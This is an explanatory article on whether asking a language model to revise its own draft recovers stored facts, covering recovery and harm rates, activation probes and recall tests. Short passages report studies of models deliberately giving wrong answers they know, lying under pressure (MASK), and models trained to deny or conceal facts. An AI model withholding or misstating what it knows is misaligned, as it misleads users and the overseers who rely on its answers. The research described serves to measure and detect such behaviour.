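# Does revising a draft draw more knowledge out of a language model than answering directly?

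## What revising a draft means, and how its effect is counted

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and in learning to predict that text, the model stores many facts, such as who wrote a book or where a band first played. It does not reliably produce those facts on request, and may get a question wrong but then get it right when the question is reworded. Latent knowledge is information that some test shows a model has stored but that its ordinary answers do not state. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the best available test brings out of a model and what its ordinary answers show.

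One simple way to try to narrow the gap is to give the model its own answer and ask for a better one. Researchers usually call this self-correction, and they disagree about how well it works, partly because the term covers procedures that test quite different things and partly because they often report only the accuracy before and after revision.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Charles" should be very likely. Once "Charles" is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "Darwin" should be the most likely. This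 repeats until the model generates a token that marks the end.

A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. Most systems instead draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the most probable word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95.

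Random sampling and greedy decoding can both miss a model's most probable answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns 45% to "Oasis", 25% to "The Stone Roses", 20% to "The Smiths" and 10% to "The Fall". A single random draw would be wrong 55% of the time. Greedy decoding would be wrong every time. It would pick "The" first, because the three names that begin with "The" total 55%, and then "Stone Roses", the most probable continuation.

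Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inside-Out* that a model's knowledge should not be judged by one generated answer, partly because of such locally best choices. The answer also varies with the wording of the question and the decoding method. To reduce the effect of chance, Calderon and colleagues collect eight answers to each question at temperature 1 and count the question as answered correctly only if more than half of the gradable answers are right.

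### Drafts, critiques and revisions

In direct generation, the model answers once, with no draft to review. It may still write some text, called thinking, before its final answer, either because the prompt asks for steps or because its developers trained it to do so. Direct answers with thinking and direct answers without it are separate baselines to compare revision against.

In the two-step procedure, the model reconsiders its first answer, called the draft. Suppose the draft answer to the Boardwalk question is "The Stone Roses". A second prompt contains the question, the draft and an instruction to reconsider, and the model answers again. The three-step procedure adds a critique between the draft and the new answer. The model writes comments on the draft, perhaps that the Stone Roses come from the right city but that nothing links their first concert to this club. A third prompt then contains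 the question, the draft and the critique, and the model answers again. It may change its answer to "Oasis", repeat the draft, or switch to "The Smiths".

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-step form for logic problems and word games, and the three-step form for hard reasoning and expert-level questions. Its critique prompt tells the model not to assume that the draft is right or wrong, and not to write a new answer yet. Other papers give much less detailed instructions. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mostly just repeats the question after the draft. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 open models, uses a cautious default prompt: "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question."

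Prompting a model to revise a draft does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so it cannot add a fact to what the model has stored. It changes only the text the model reads, and therefore the probabilities the model computes. A critique that mentions Manchester bands of the early 1990s might make "Oasis" more probable than it was with the question alone. A wrong draft might equally make the model more likely to repeat the error.

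### Why outside feedback changes the question

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own draft without tools, search results, correct answers or other outside feedback. If a search engine supplies a page about Oasis and the model then answers "Oasis", the answer could have come from the page, so the experiment does not show that the model had the fact stored. Revision with outside feedback can be very useful in practice, but only intrinsic self-correction tests whether the second pass draws on the model's own knowledge.

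Outside feedback can be as small as one word. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a paper on how models revise, describes a test in which the experimenters tell the model whether its first answer was correct. On a question with four choices, a model that is told "incorrect" and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found that published experiments had used correct answers in a similar way. In tests of a method called RCI Prompting, for example, the experimenters checked each draft against the correct answer and sent only the wrong ones back for revision. Revision therefore could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the results leave out any harm of that kind.

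As a second condition, Kamoi and colleagues require the draft to be the best the model can produce with the same resources. Otherwise, a gain from revision may show only that the first prompt was careless, an objection they raise even against some tests of Self-Refine, an early revision method. Similarly, if a system searches the web while revising but not while drafting, the gain may come from the search, which it could have done before answering.

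### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Even in a clean intrinsic experiment, drafts can be wrong for different reasons. The model may never have stored the fact, because its training text lacked it or the network was too small to retain it. It may have stored the fact but fail to recall it, or it may be able to state the fact but leave it out of its answer.

Accuracy on a set of questions doesn't show whether a model failed to encode a fact or encoded it but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues therefore test encoding separately. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it was learned, for instance by completing the original encyclopedia passage, cut off just before the answer. Recall means producing the encoded fact in answer to a question, without seeing the answer. A model may complete a passage on the early history of Oasis with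 the name of the club, but fail to name the band when given the club.

Withholding has a different cause. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might supply dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it readily answered correctly under ordinary instructions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the same contrast to measure honesty. It takes the answer a model gives without pressure to mislead, requires that the model's answers to related questions agree with it, and compares it with what the model states under pressure. It measures accuracy separately, by comparing the unpressured answer with the truth.

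If a model never stored a fact, revising a draft can reach the right answer only by inference from other facts or by luck. If the model stored the fact but failed to recall it, revision changes the context, which might help the model recall it. This is the case that matters for latent knowledge. If the model is withholding the fact, revision might also produce it, but so would removing the instruction that caused the withholding. Ordinary test questions give a model little reason to withhold anything, so most experiments on revision only need to distinguish missing knowledge from failed recall.

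### Four outcomes and one formula

For each question, the draft is right or wrong and the revised answer is right or wrong. That makes four outcomes:

- right to right, where revision preserves a correct answer
- right to wrong, where it spoils one
- wrong to right, where it repairs an error
- wrong to wrong, where the error persists, with the same wrong answer or a new one

The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. These are Zhang's terms. Yang and colleagues count the same events but report the share of initially right answers that stay right, which is one minus the harm rate.

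Call the initial accuracy *a*, the recovery rate *r* and the harm rate *h*, and take *N* questions. The model starts with *aN* right answers. Revision spoils *h* × *aN* of them. It also repairs *r* × (1 − *a*)*N* of the wrong ones. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *N* gives

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Revision helps when the first term is larger than the second. Dividing both by (1 − *a*) × *h* turns this into the break-even condition:

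*r* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the ratio of right drafts to wrong ones. A model that starts at 80% accuracy has four right answers it could spoil for each wrong one it could fix, so revision raises its accuracy only if its recovery rate is more than four times its harm rate.

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical model with a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 10%, on three sets of 1,000 questions.

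| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 180 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 54% | +14 |
| 75% | 75 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 75% | 0 |
| 80% | 60 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 78% | −2 |

The same revision behaviour gains 14 points on the hard set and loses 2 on the easy one. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that for revision to raise accuracy, the recovery rate must exceed 3 times the harm rate at 75% initial accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a model that corrected every error would still lose accuracy if it spoiled more than one in 19 of its right answers.

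The effect appears in Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for two models without trained thinking. Llama3-8B-Instruct had a recovery rate of 44.9% and a harm rate of 8.3%, a ratio of about 5.4. GPT-4 Turbo's rates were 23.9% and 3.2%, a better ratio of about 7.5. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while the weaker Llama model's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo needed a ratio of almost 15 to keep its accuracy from falling.

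### Reading the rates

The formula holds exactly for any set of questions scored before and after revision, but it is less reliable for predicting a new result because the two rates vary. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a recovery rate of 16.7% for DeepSeek, the strongest of three models at 94% initial accuracy, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. The errors that a strong model still makes may be the hard ones. So in the invented example, a model that starts at 80% would probably not keep the recovery rate it had at 40%.

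The rates also depend on how the model is told to revise. Yang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, general exam questions and yes-or-no reading questions. When they merely asked again, the model corrected an average of 29.3% of its wrong answers and spoiled 9.1% of its right ones. When they told it to look for mistakes, it corrected 48.7% and spoiled 32.2%. By the formula, the more critical prompt lowers the initial accuracy at which revision stops raising accuracy from about 76% to about 60%.

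If the rates stayed constant from round to round, repeated revision would bring accuracy to the same level from any starting point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives that level as *r* / (*r* + *h*), which is also the break-even accuracy. For the invented model, it is 75%. Accuracy that starts at 40% rises to 54% after one round and 62.4% after two, while accuracy that starts at 80% falls to 78% and then 76.8%. Over five rounds on eight models of the GPT-4 Turbo generation and earlier, the measured curves closely followed the predicted ones.

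Many papers report only the accuracy before and after revision, which gives the difference between repairs and losses but not the number of either. Reitich reworks a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 mathematics problems after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Nine drafts were wrong. The model may have repaired none of them and spoiled eight right answers, a recovery rate of 0%, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, a recovery rate of 100%.

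A gain can hide losses in the same way. Stav and colleagues found that revision raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy from 16.5% to 23.5% on 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Revision corrected 31 wrong answers but spoiled 17 of the 33 that were originally right. Accuracy still rose because the model had started with 167 wrong answers, which left many to correct.

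Some repairs correct only the format of an answer, without recovering a fact. Scoring software usually marks an answer it cannot parse as wrong, so if a draft has the right content in the wrong format, fixing the format counts as a repair. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), which examines open models of roughly 0.8 to 12 billion parameters, therefore separates changes of content from changes of format.

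A model can also correct a wrong draft by chance. Suppose it ignores its draft and answers the question afresh, which is known as re-solving, and is right half the time on that question. Half of its wrong drafts will become right answers, and half of its right drafts will become wrong ones. The recovery rate is then 50%, even though average accuracy is unchanged and the draft contributed nothing.

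## Evidence from inside the model: stored facts that never appear in its answers

A recovery rate doesn't show whether the model had already stored the right answers. Finding out requires a measure of the model's knowledge that doesn't depend on the answers it gives. Some researchers look for one in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a question to an answer.

### How a probe works

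A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these activations.

To build a probe for correctness, researchers give the model questions with proposed answers, some right and some wrong. They record the activations at one layer and label each record as correct or incorrect. The usual probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

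score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* the constant and σ the function that does the conversion. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the language model. Researchers then test the probe on new questions and often report its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

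*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version that used no labels. The method searched the activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, as logic requires. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to generate wrong answers.

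However, a statement and its negation can differ in ways other than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that the method may find whichever difference is most prominent, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and several later ones on data with distracting features, lopsided training examples or questions that have no definite answer, and none did reliably well. Training the probe on labels specifies which difference to look for, but the probe may then learn something from them that the model doesn't use.

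### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a model's internal or output signals rank possible answers. For one question, they take a set of correct answers, including different wordings, and a set of plausible incorrect ones. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

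Suppose the candidates for the Boardwalk question are two correct answers, "Oasis" and "the band Oasis", and three wrong ones, "The Stone Roses", "The Smiths" and "The Fall". Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. If "Oasis" outscores all three wrong answers, but "the band Oasis" outscores only "The Smiths" and "The Fall", the method ranks five pairs correctly and *K* is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect knowledge requires a *K* of 1. The full definition also averages *K* over every way of wording the question.

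This test is stricter than judging single statements because it compares answers to the same question. A classifier may correctly reject "The Smiths" only because of the model's uncertainty about the whole subject, so the rejection isn't evidence that the model has stored the right name.

The value of *K* depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities that a model assigns to its output. Two of them measure production, one using the probability of generating the answer and the other adjusting that probability for the answer's length. A third measures verification, using the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal score can use the model's activations, and Gekhman and colleagues use a linear probe applied to them.

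The scores can differ sharply. One question in their study asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. For Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, the candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Score | Answer ranked first | Pairs ranked correctly | *K* |
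|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. It never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked that answer first, but with a score of only 0.465. The probe can get a *K* of 1 by putting the answers in the right order, even if all its scores are low.

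By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than any external score and the difference is statistically significant. One good probe is enough to set the internal figure, but nobody can try every external score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three, so a better way of using the output probabilities could shrink the gap they found.

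### The size of the gap in three small models

The study tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, none of which was trained to think before answering. The prompts asked for the answer alone, so the models answered directly. About 1,700 questions asked who someone was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. Such questions usually have one right answer among many possible ones, so guessing seldom works.

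For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. The reference answer did not come up for 64% of questions, so they added it. A larger model from a different family graded the answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that the same model had generated at a high temperature. If they had mixed right answers to easy questions with wrong answers to hard ones, the probe might have learned only to spot questions that the model could answer.

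The probe gave a higher average *K* than every external score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

The probability the model assigned to "True" was the best external score throughout, and it is why Llama's gap is so small. Some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers therefore appears when the model judges a proposed answer, as it does in a critique. The rest was detectable only with a probe on the activations, which a prompt to revise does not provide.

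In 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate when the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Asking these questions again is very unlikely to help, because 1,000 wrong samples in a row suggest that each attempt has less than about a 0.3% chance of being right. Revision could recover such a fact only if the draft or critique greatly raised the probability of the right answer. Thinking before answering might have the same effect, but this experiment did not test it.

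Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples. These are the average results for the three models:

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| A right answer whenever the samples contain one | 44.3% |

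The probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Adding the reference answer would bring a further relative gain of about 40%, but this isn't possible in practice because somebody must already know the answer to add it. The last row shows that the probe also failed to select many right answers that the models generated, though some of those may have been lucky guesses.

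A large gap in *K* did not mean that many answers could be recovered. Gemma had the largest gap, but using the probe to choose answers improved its accuracy by only 4.4%, compared with 14.9% for Llama, which had the smallest. *K* rises with every pair ranked in the right order, but the probe chooses a correct answer only when it ranks one first.

### Other explanations for the probe's success

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers do not use. "Knowledge" in the sense of *K* is therefore weaker than in the everyday sense, because it does not require the model to be able to act on the fact.

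Some probes predict a model's errors from features of the question. If a model makes many mistakes about history, for example, a probe can succeed by detecting history questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that such a probe would indicate that the model knows nothing about Abraham Lincoln even if it does. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps topic and difficulty constant. *K* makes the same comparison, so this objection does not affect the 40% figure.

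The wording of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments. A classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. In Gekhman and colleagues' training data, every right answer matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd text. Their probe may have learned to score well-formed names higher, and Gekhman and colleagues did not compare it with a classifier trained on the answer text alone. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since many of the wrong candidates, like "BMW", were well-formed names too.

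Villuri and colleagues also asked whether a probe was needed. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 proposed conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89. The model favoured "yes" so strongly that "yes" always scored higher than "no". Correcting that bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

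This kind of bias can't explain the gap in *K*, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The task was also different, since the prompt contained the premises and the model had no stored fact to recall. But the result is a reason to doubt that a large gap in small models will persist in larger ones, and Gekhman and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters.

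A further check is whether another model's activations would predict a model's correctness just as well as its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a predictor trained on many models' answers did at least as well as one trained on a model's own, and concluded that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and at first found much the same. But any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so predicting one model's correctness largely predicted the other's. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

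This is the best evidence that probes detect something specific to a model's own store of facts, though the effect is small. The evidence is also indirect, because Ashuach and colleagues' probes predicted from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, and did not rank possible answers.

The probes may detect recall itself, whether or not the recalled answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama has strong links to Chicago, and the model produces this error in much the same way as it would a correct fact. In LLaMA-3-8B, methods for detecting errors had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 when the wrong answer had no strong link to the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when it did. About 16% of the model's errors had such a link, and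 these errors were more common for well-known subjects. If a draft contains such an error, the model's activations may give little sign of it.

The signal also depends on wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUC of at least 0.96 before the changes, and did worse the less the text resembled ordinary writing. The researchers trained new probes on the altered text, so the decline came from the activations rather than from a mismatch between the probes' training and test data. The same decline appeared in all four model families they tested. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, although their definition calls for an average over many. A *K* of 1 in their results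 may therefore reflect knowledge available under that wording but not under another.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. Calderon and colleagues provide a separate check, because they test for stored facts by varying the question and need no access to activations.

### Models trained to withhold a fact

Nobody knows for certain what a model has stored about an ordinary question. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. A second, smaller model then tried to guess the fact. Information from the trained model's activations improved its guesses in most settings, while the same information from the model before this training mostly did not. However, the most effective methods used only generated text. *Censored LLMs as a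 Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a less artificial case, in which Qwen3 models conceal correct information on sensitive topics. These experiments show that activations can reveal a fact missing from a model's answers, but a model trained to suppress a fact may differ from one that fails to recall it.

### Probe readings and revision

No published study appears to have used a probe to measure a model's knowledge of facts and compared it with the model's answers before and after revision. The closest work is on mathematics. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's prompted, written-out reasoning would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

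The signal did not lead to better answers. When the researchers had the models retry every problem, accuracy fell from 60% to 57% for the 3B model and from 70% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B. When they allowed retries only on wrong solutions, which requires knowing the correct answers, each model gained one point. For the 3B model, that means retrying fixed one of every 40 wrong solutions, a recovery rate of 2.5%. If retrying every problem fixed the same errors, it must also have spoiled about four of every 60 right solutions to lose three points overall, a harm rate of nearly 7%.

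Choosing among several solutions by probe score did not help much either. With 12 solutions per problem, the 3B model solved 62% of problems this way, compared with 75% when it took the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of problems. A probe that predicts failure in general may still be poor at picking the correct solution from several.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) looked for a signal inside the model that would predict a successful correction. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters revised its wrong answers to 30 mathematics problems, each under five conditions. A probe was 57.3% accurate at predicting which errors the model would correct, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. The probe used only an average of the final layer's activations, so there may still be a signal elsewhere in the model.

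Neither result settles the question for facts. Yuan and colleagues contrast errors in reasoning, which they could not fix by changing activations, with stored facts, which earlier researchers had located and edited. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) improves accuracy by adjusting activations so that a model's choice agrees with what a probe finds. But that method changes activations directly, while revision changes only the text the model reads.

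A direct test would take factual questions that a model initially answers wrongly and split them by whether the probe ranks the right answer first. It would then compare how often revision corrects the answers in each group. If revision draws out stored facts, the correction rate should be clearly higher where the probe ranks the right answer first. Similar rates would suggest that the corrections come from guessing or inference.

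## Evidence from asking about the same fact in different ways

Researchers can also look for stored facts by asking about one fact in several ways, without reading the model's activations. A model may fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, yet pick Oasis from a list of four bands. The main argument for revision starts from this difference between producing an answer and recognising one.

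### The argument from judging to revising

The argument has three premises:

- A model judges proposed answers more accurately than it produces answers.
- A draft gives the model a proposed answer to judge.
- After rejecting a wrong draft, the model can produce the right answer.

If all three hold, revision should recover facts that direct generation misses. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that work on self-correction generally assumes models judge better than they produce. But the argument also assumes that a model that rejects a wrong answer can then find the right one, and for facts this assumption is weaker.

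Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early version of the argument in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022): "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." They also raised the objection that a model that understood its errors might have avoided them.

### How researchers measure the gap

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model judges answers than it produces them. Subtracting the accuracy of its answers from the accuracy of its judgements can mislead, because guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no judgement and almost never on an open question. One way to avoid this is to use the model's judgements to choose among its own answers, and measure how much better the chosen ones are.

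Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques. They then compared three scores:

- generating: the average quality of a single summary
- discriminating: the quality of the better of two summaries, as chosen by the model's own judgement of whether each has flaws
- critiquing: the quality of the better of two summaries, as chosen by how serious a flaw the model's critique of each one identifies

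People decided whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. Discriminating beat generating on every task that the models could do at all. On summaries, discriminating also beat critiquing, by about the same amount at every model size. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the models had relevant knowledge that they did not put into their critiques. But critiquing beat discriminating on addition and reading comprehension. A model may also judge summaries well by noticing a writing style that often goes with flaws, without detecting any particular flaw.

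The larger models could also improve their summaries by revising them. Revising with a critique helped more than revising without one, but only when the model generated several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Small models gained little or nothing. In all these tests the passage was in the prompt, so a model could check its summary against the text and did not have to recall anything from training.

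Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a formula. A model generates many answers to a question and judges each one. The judgements become weights, in the simplest case 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one, gives a filtered set of answers. If *J* is average accuracy, then

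gap = *J*(filtered answers) − *J*(all answers)

In the invented Boardwalk example, the model answers "Oasis" 45% of the time and "The Stone Roses" 25%. If it accepts these two answers and rejects all others, "Oasis" makes up 45 of the remaining 70 percentage points, so accuracy rises to 64% and the gap is 19 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. In this example, the relative gap is 19 out of 55, or 35%.

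The formula counts only answers that the model generates. If the model never answers "Oasis", filtering cannot add that answer, and the gap is zero even if the model would recognise the name.

### Facts, puzzles and matters of taste

A gap in one kind of task says little about another. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds: computational, aesthetic and factual.

Sudoku is an example of a computational gap. Solving a puzzle takes a search, but checking a solution only means going through the rows, columns and blocks, and the prompt contains everything needed for the check. An aesthetic gap appears when a model prefers better writing than it can produce, and there is no objective way to score it.

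For facts, the gap between answering and checking is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A sudoku solution can be checked against the rules, but checking that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk takes the same stored fact as naming the band. Checking may still be easier, because the model only has to choose between "true" and "false" rather than generate one particular name out of everything it could write.

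Song and colleagues measured the gap on both puzzles and facts. They sampled 128 answers to each question from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or to think before answering. The puzzles were small sudoku grids, and the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step on them. The factual questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2, a family of open models, with gaps in percentage points.

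| Model | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Facts accuracy | Facts gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

Filtering roughly tripled the largest model's accuracy on sudoku but barely changed accuracy on factual questions for models of any size. On mathematics problems, filtering helped medium and large models when they wrote out their reasons before judging. Song and colleagues suggest that answering a factual question depends only on whether the model has learned the fact, so judging adds little.

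Another explanation is that these models may have been able to recognise many right answers they never generated, which the formula for the gap would not count. Either way, the result is evidence against a simple form of self-checking for facts, in which a model picks the best of its own answers. It is consistent with the small gain that Gekhman and colleagues found when a probe chose among 1,000 samples.

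### Why rejecting a wrong draft is not enough

The argument for revision needs a generation-verification gap, because a model that can't tell right drafts from wrong ones has no basis for changing one and keeping the other. But the gap alone doesn't guarantee a better answer. Suppose a model changes its answer only after rejecting the draft. Let *d* be the chance that it rejects a wrong draft and *q* the chance that its replacement is then right. The recovery rate is

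*r* = *d* × *q*

On a yes-or-no question, *q* is 1, because rejecting "yes" leaves only "no". With four choices, guessing blindly among the remaining three gives a *q* of one third. On an open question, such as the one about the Boardwalk, rejecting "The Stone Roses" leaves every other band, so *q* depends almost entirely on whether the model can now recall the right name.

Right drafts matter too. If the model rejects a right draft with probability *e*, and its replacement is wrong with probability 1 − *s*, the harm rate is

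*h* = *e* × (1 − *s*)

Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, with thinking set to low, for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model will accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. It is therefore much more useful for judging between two given answers than for producing one.

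A model revising its own draft is given only one answer, so if it rejects that answer, it has to come up with another. Suppose that whenever GPT-5.4 rejected a score, it had a 10% chance of replacing it with the right one, a figure invented for this example. The recovery rate would be 0.88 × 0.10, or 8.8%, and the harm rate 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%. Accuracy would fall from 50% to about 45%, even though the model judges scores well. To keep accuracy from falling, at least 18.5% of its replacements would have to be right.

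The 88% is also probably too high for real drafts. Davidson and colleagues made the wrong scores by randomly changing the right ones by up to ten points. A wrong score in a real draft is one to which the model itself assigned a high probability, so the model is likely to reject it less often.

### WikiProfile: testing storage and recall separately

How often a replacement can be right depends on how often the model has stored the fact. To measure this, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. A Gemini model wrote the questions and used Google Search to discard any with more than one possible answer. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI.

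One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions about it fall into three groups:

- Two test encoding. One gives the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, for the model to complete. The other gives the same text and asks for the name.
- Four test recall without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a conversational wording.
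- Four test recognition. They repeat the recall questions with four answers to choose from.

A model gets eight attempts at each question and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding question, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers always turn thinking off for the encoding questions, because a model that thinks might work out an answer it hasn't stored. They run the recall questions both with and without thinking.

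Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

- direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking
- recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking
- recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking
- encoding failure: neither encoded nor known
- inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking, perhaps because the model deduced the answer or the encoding questions missed the fact

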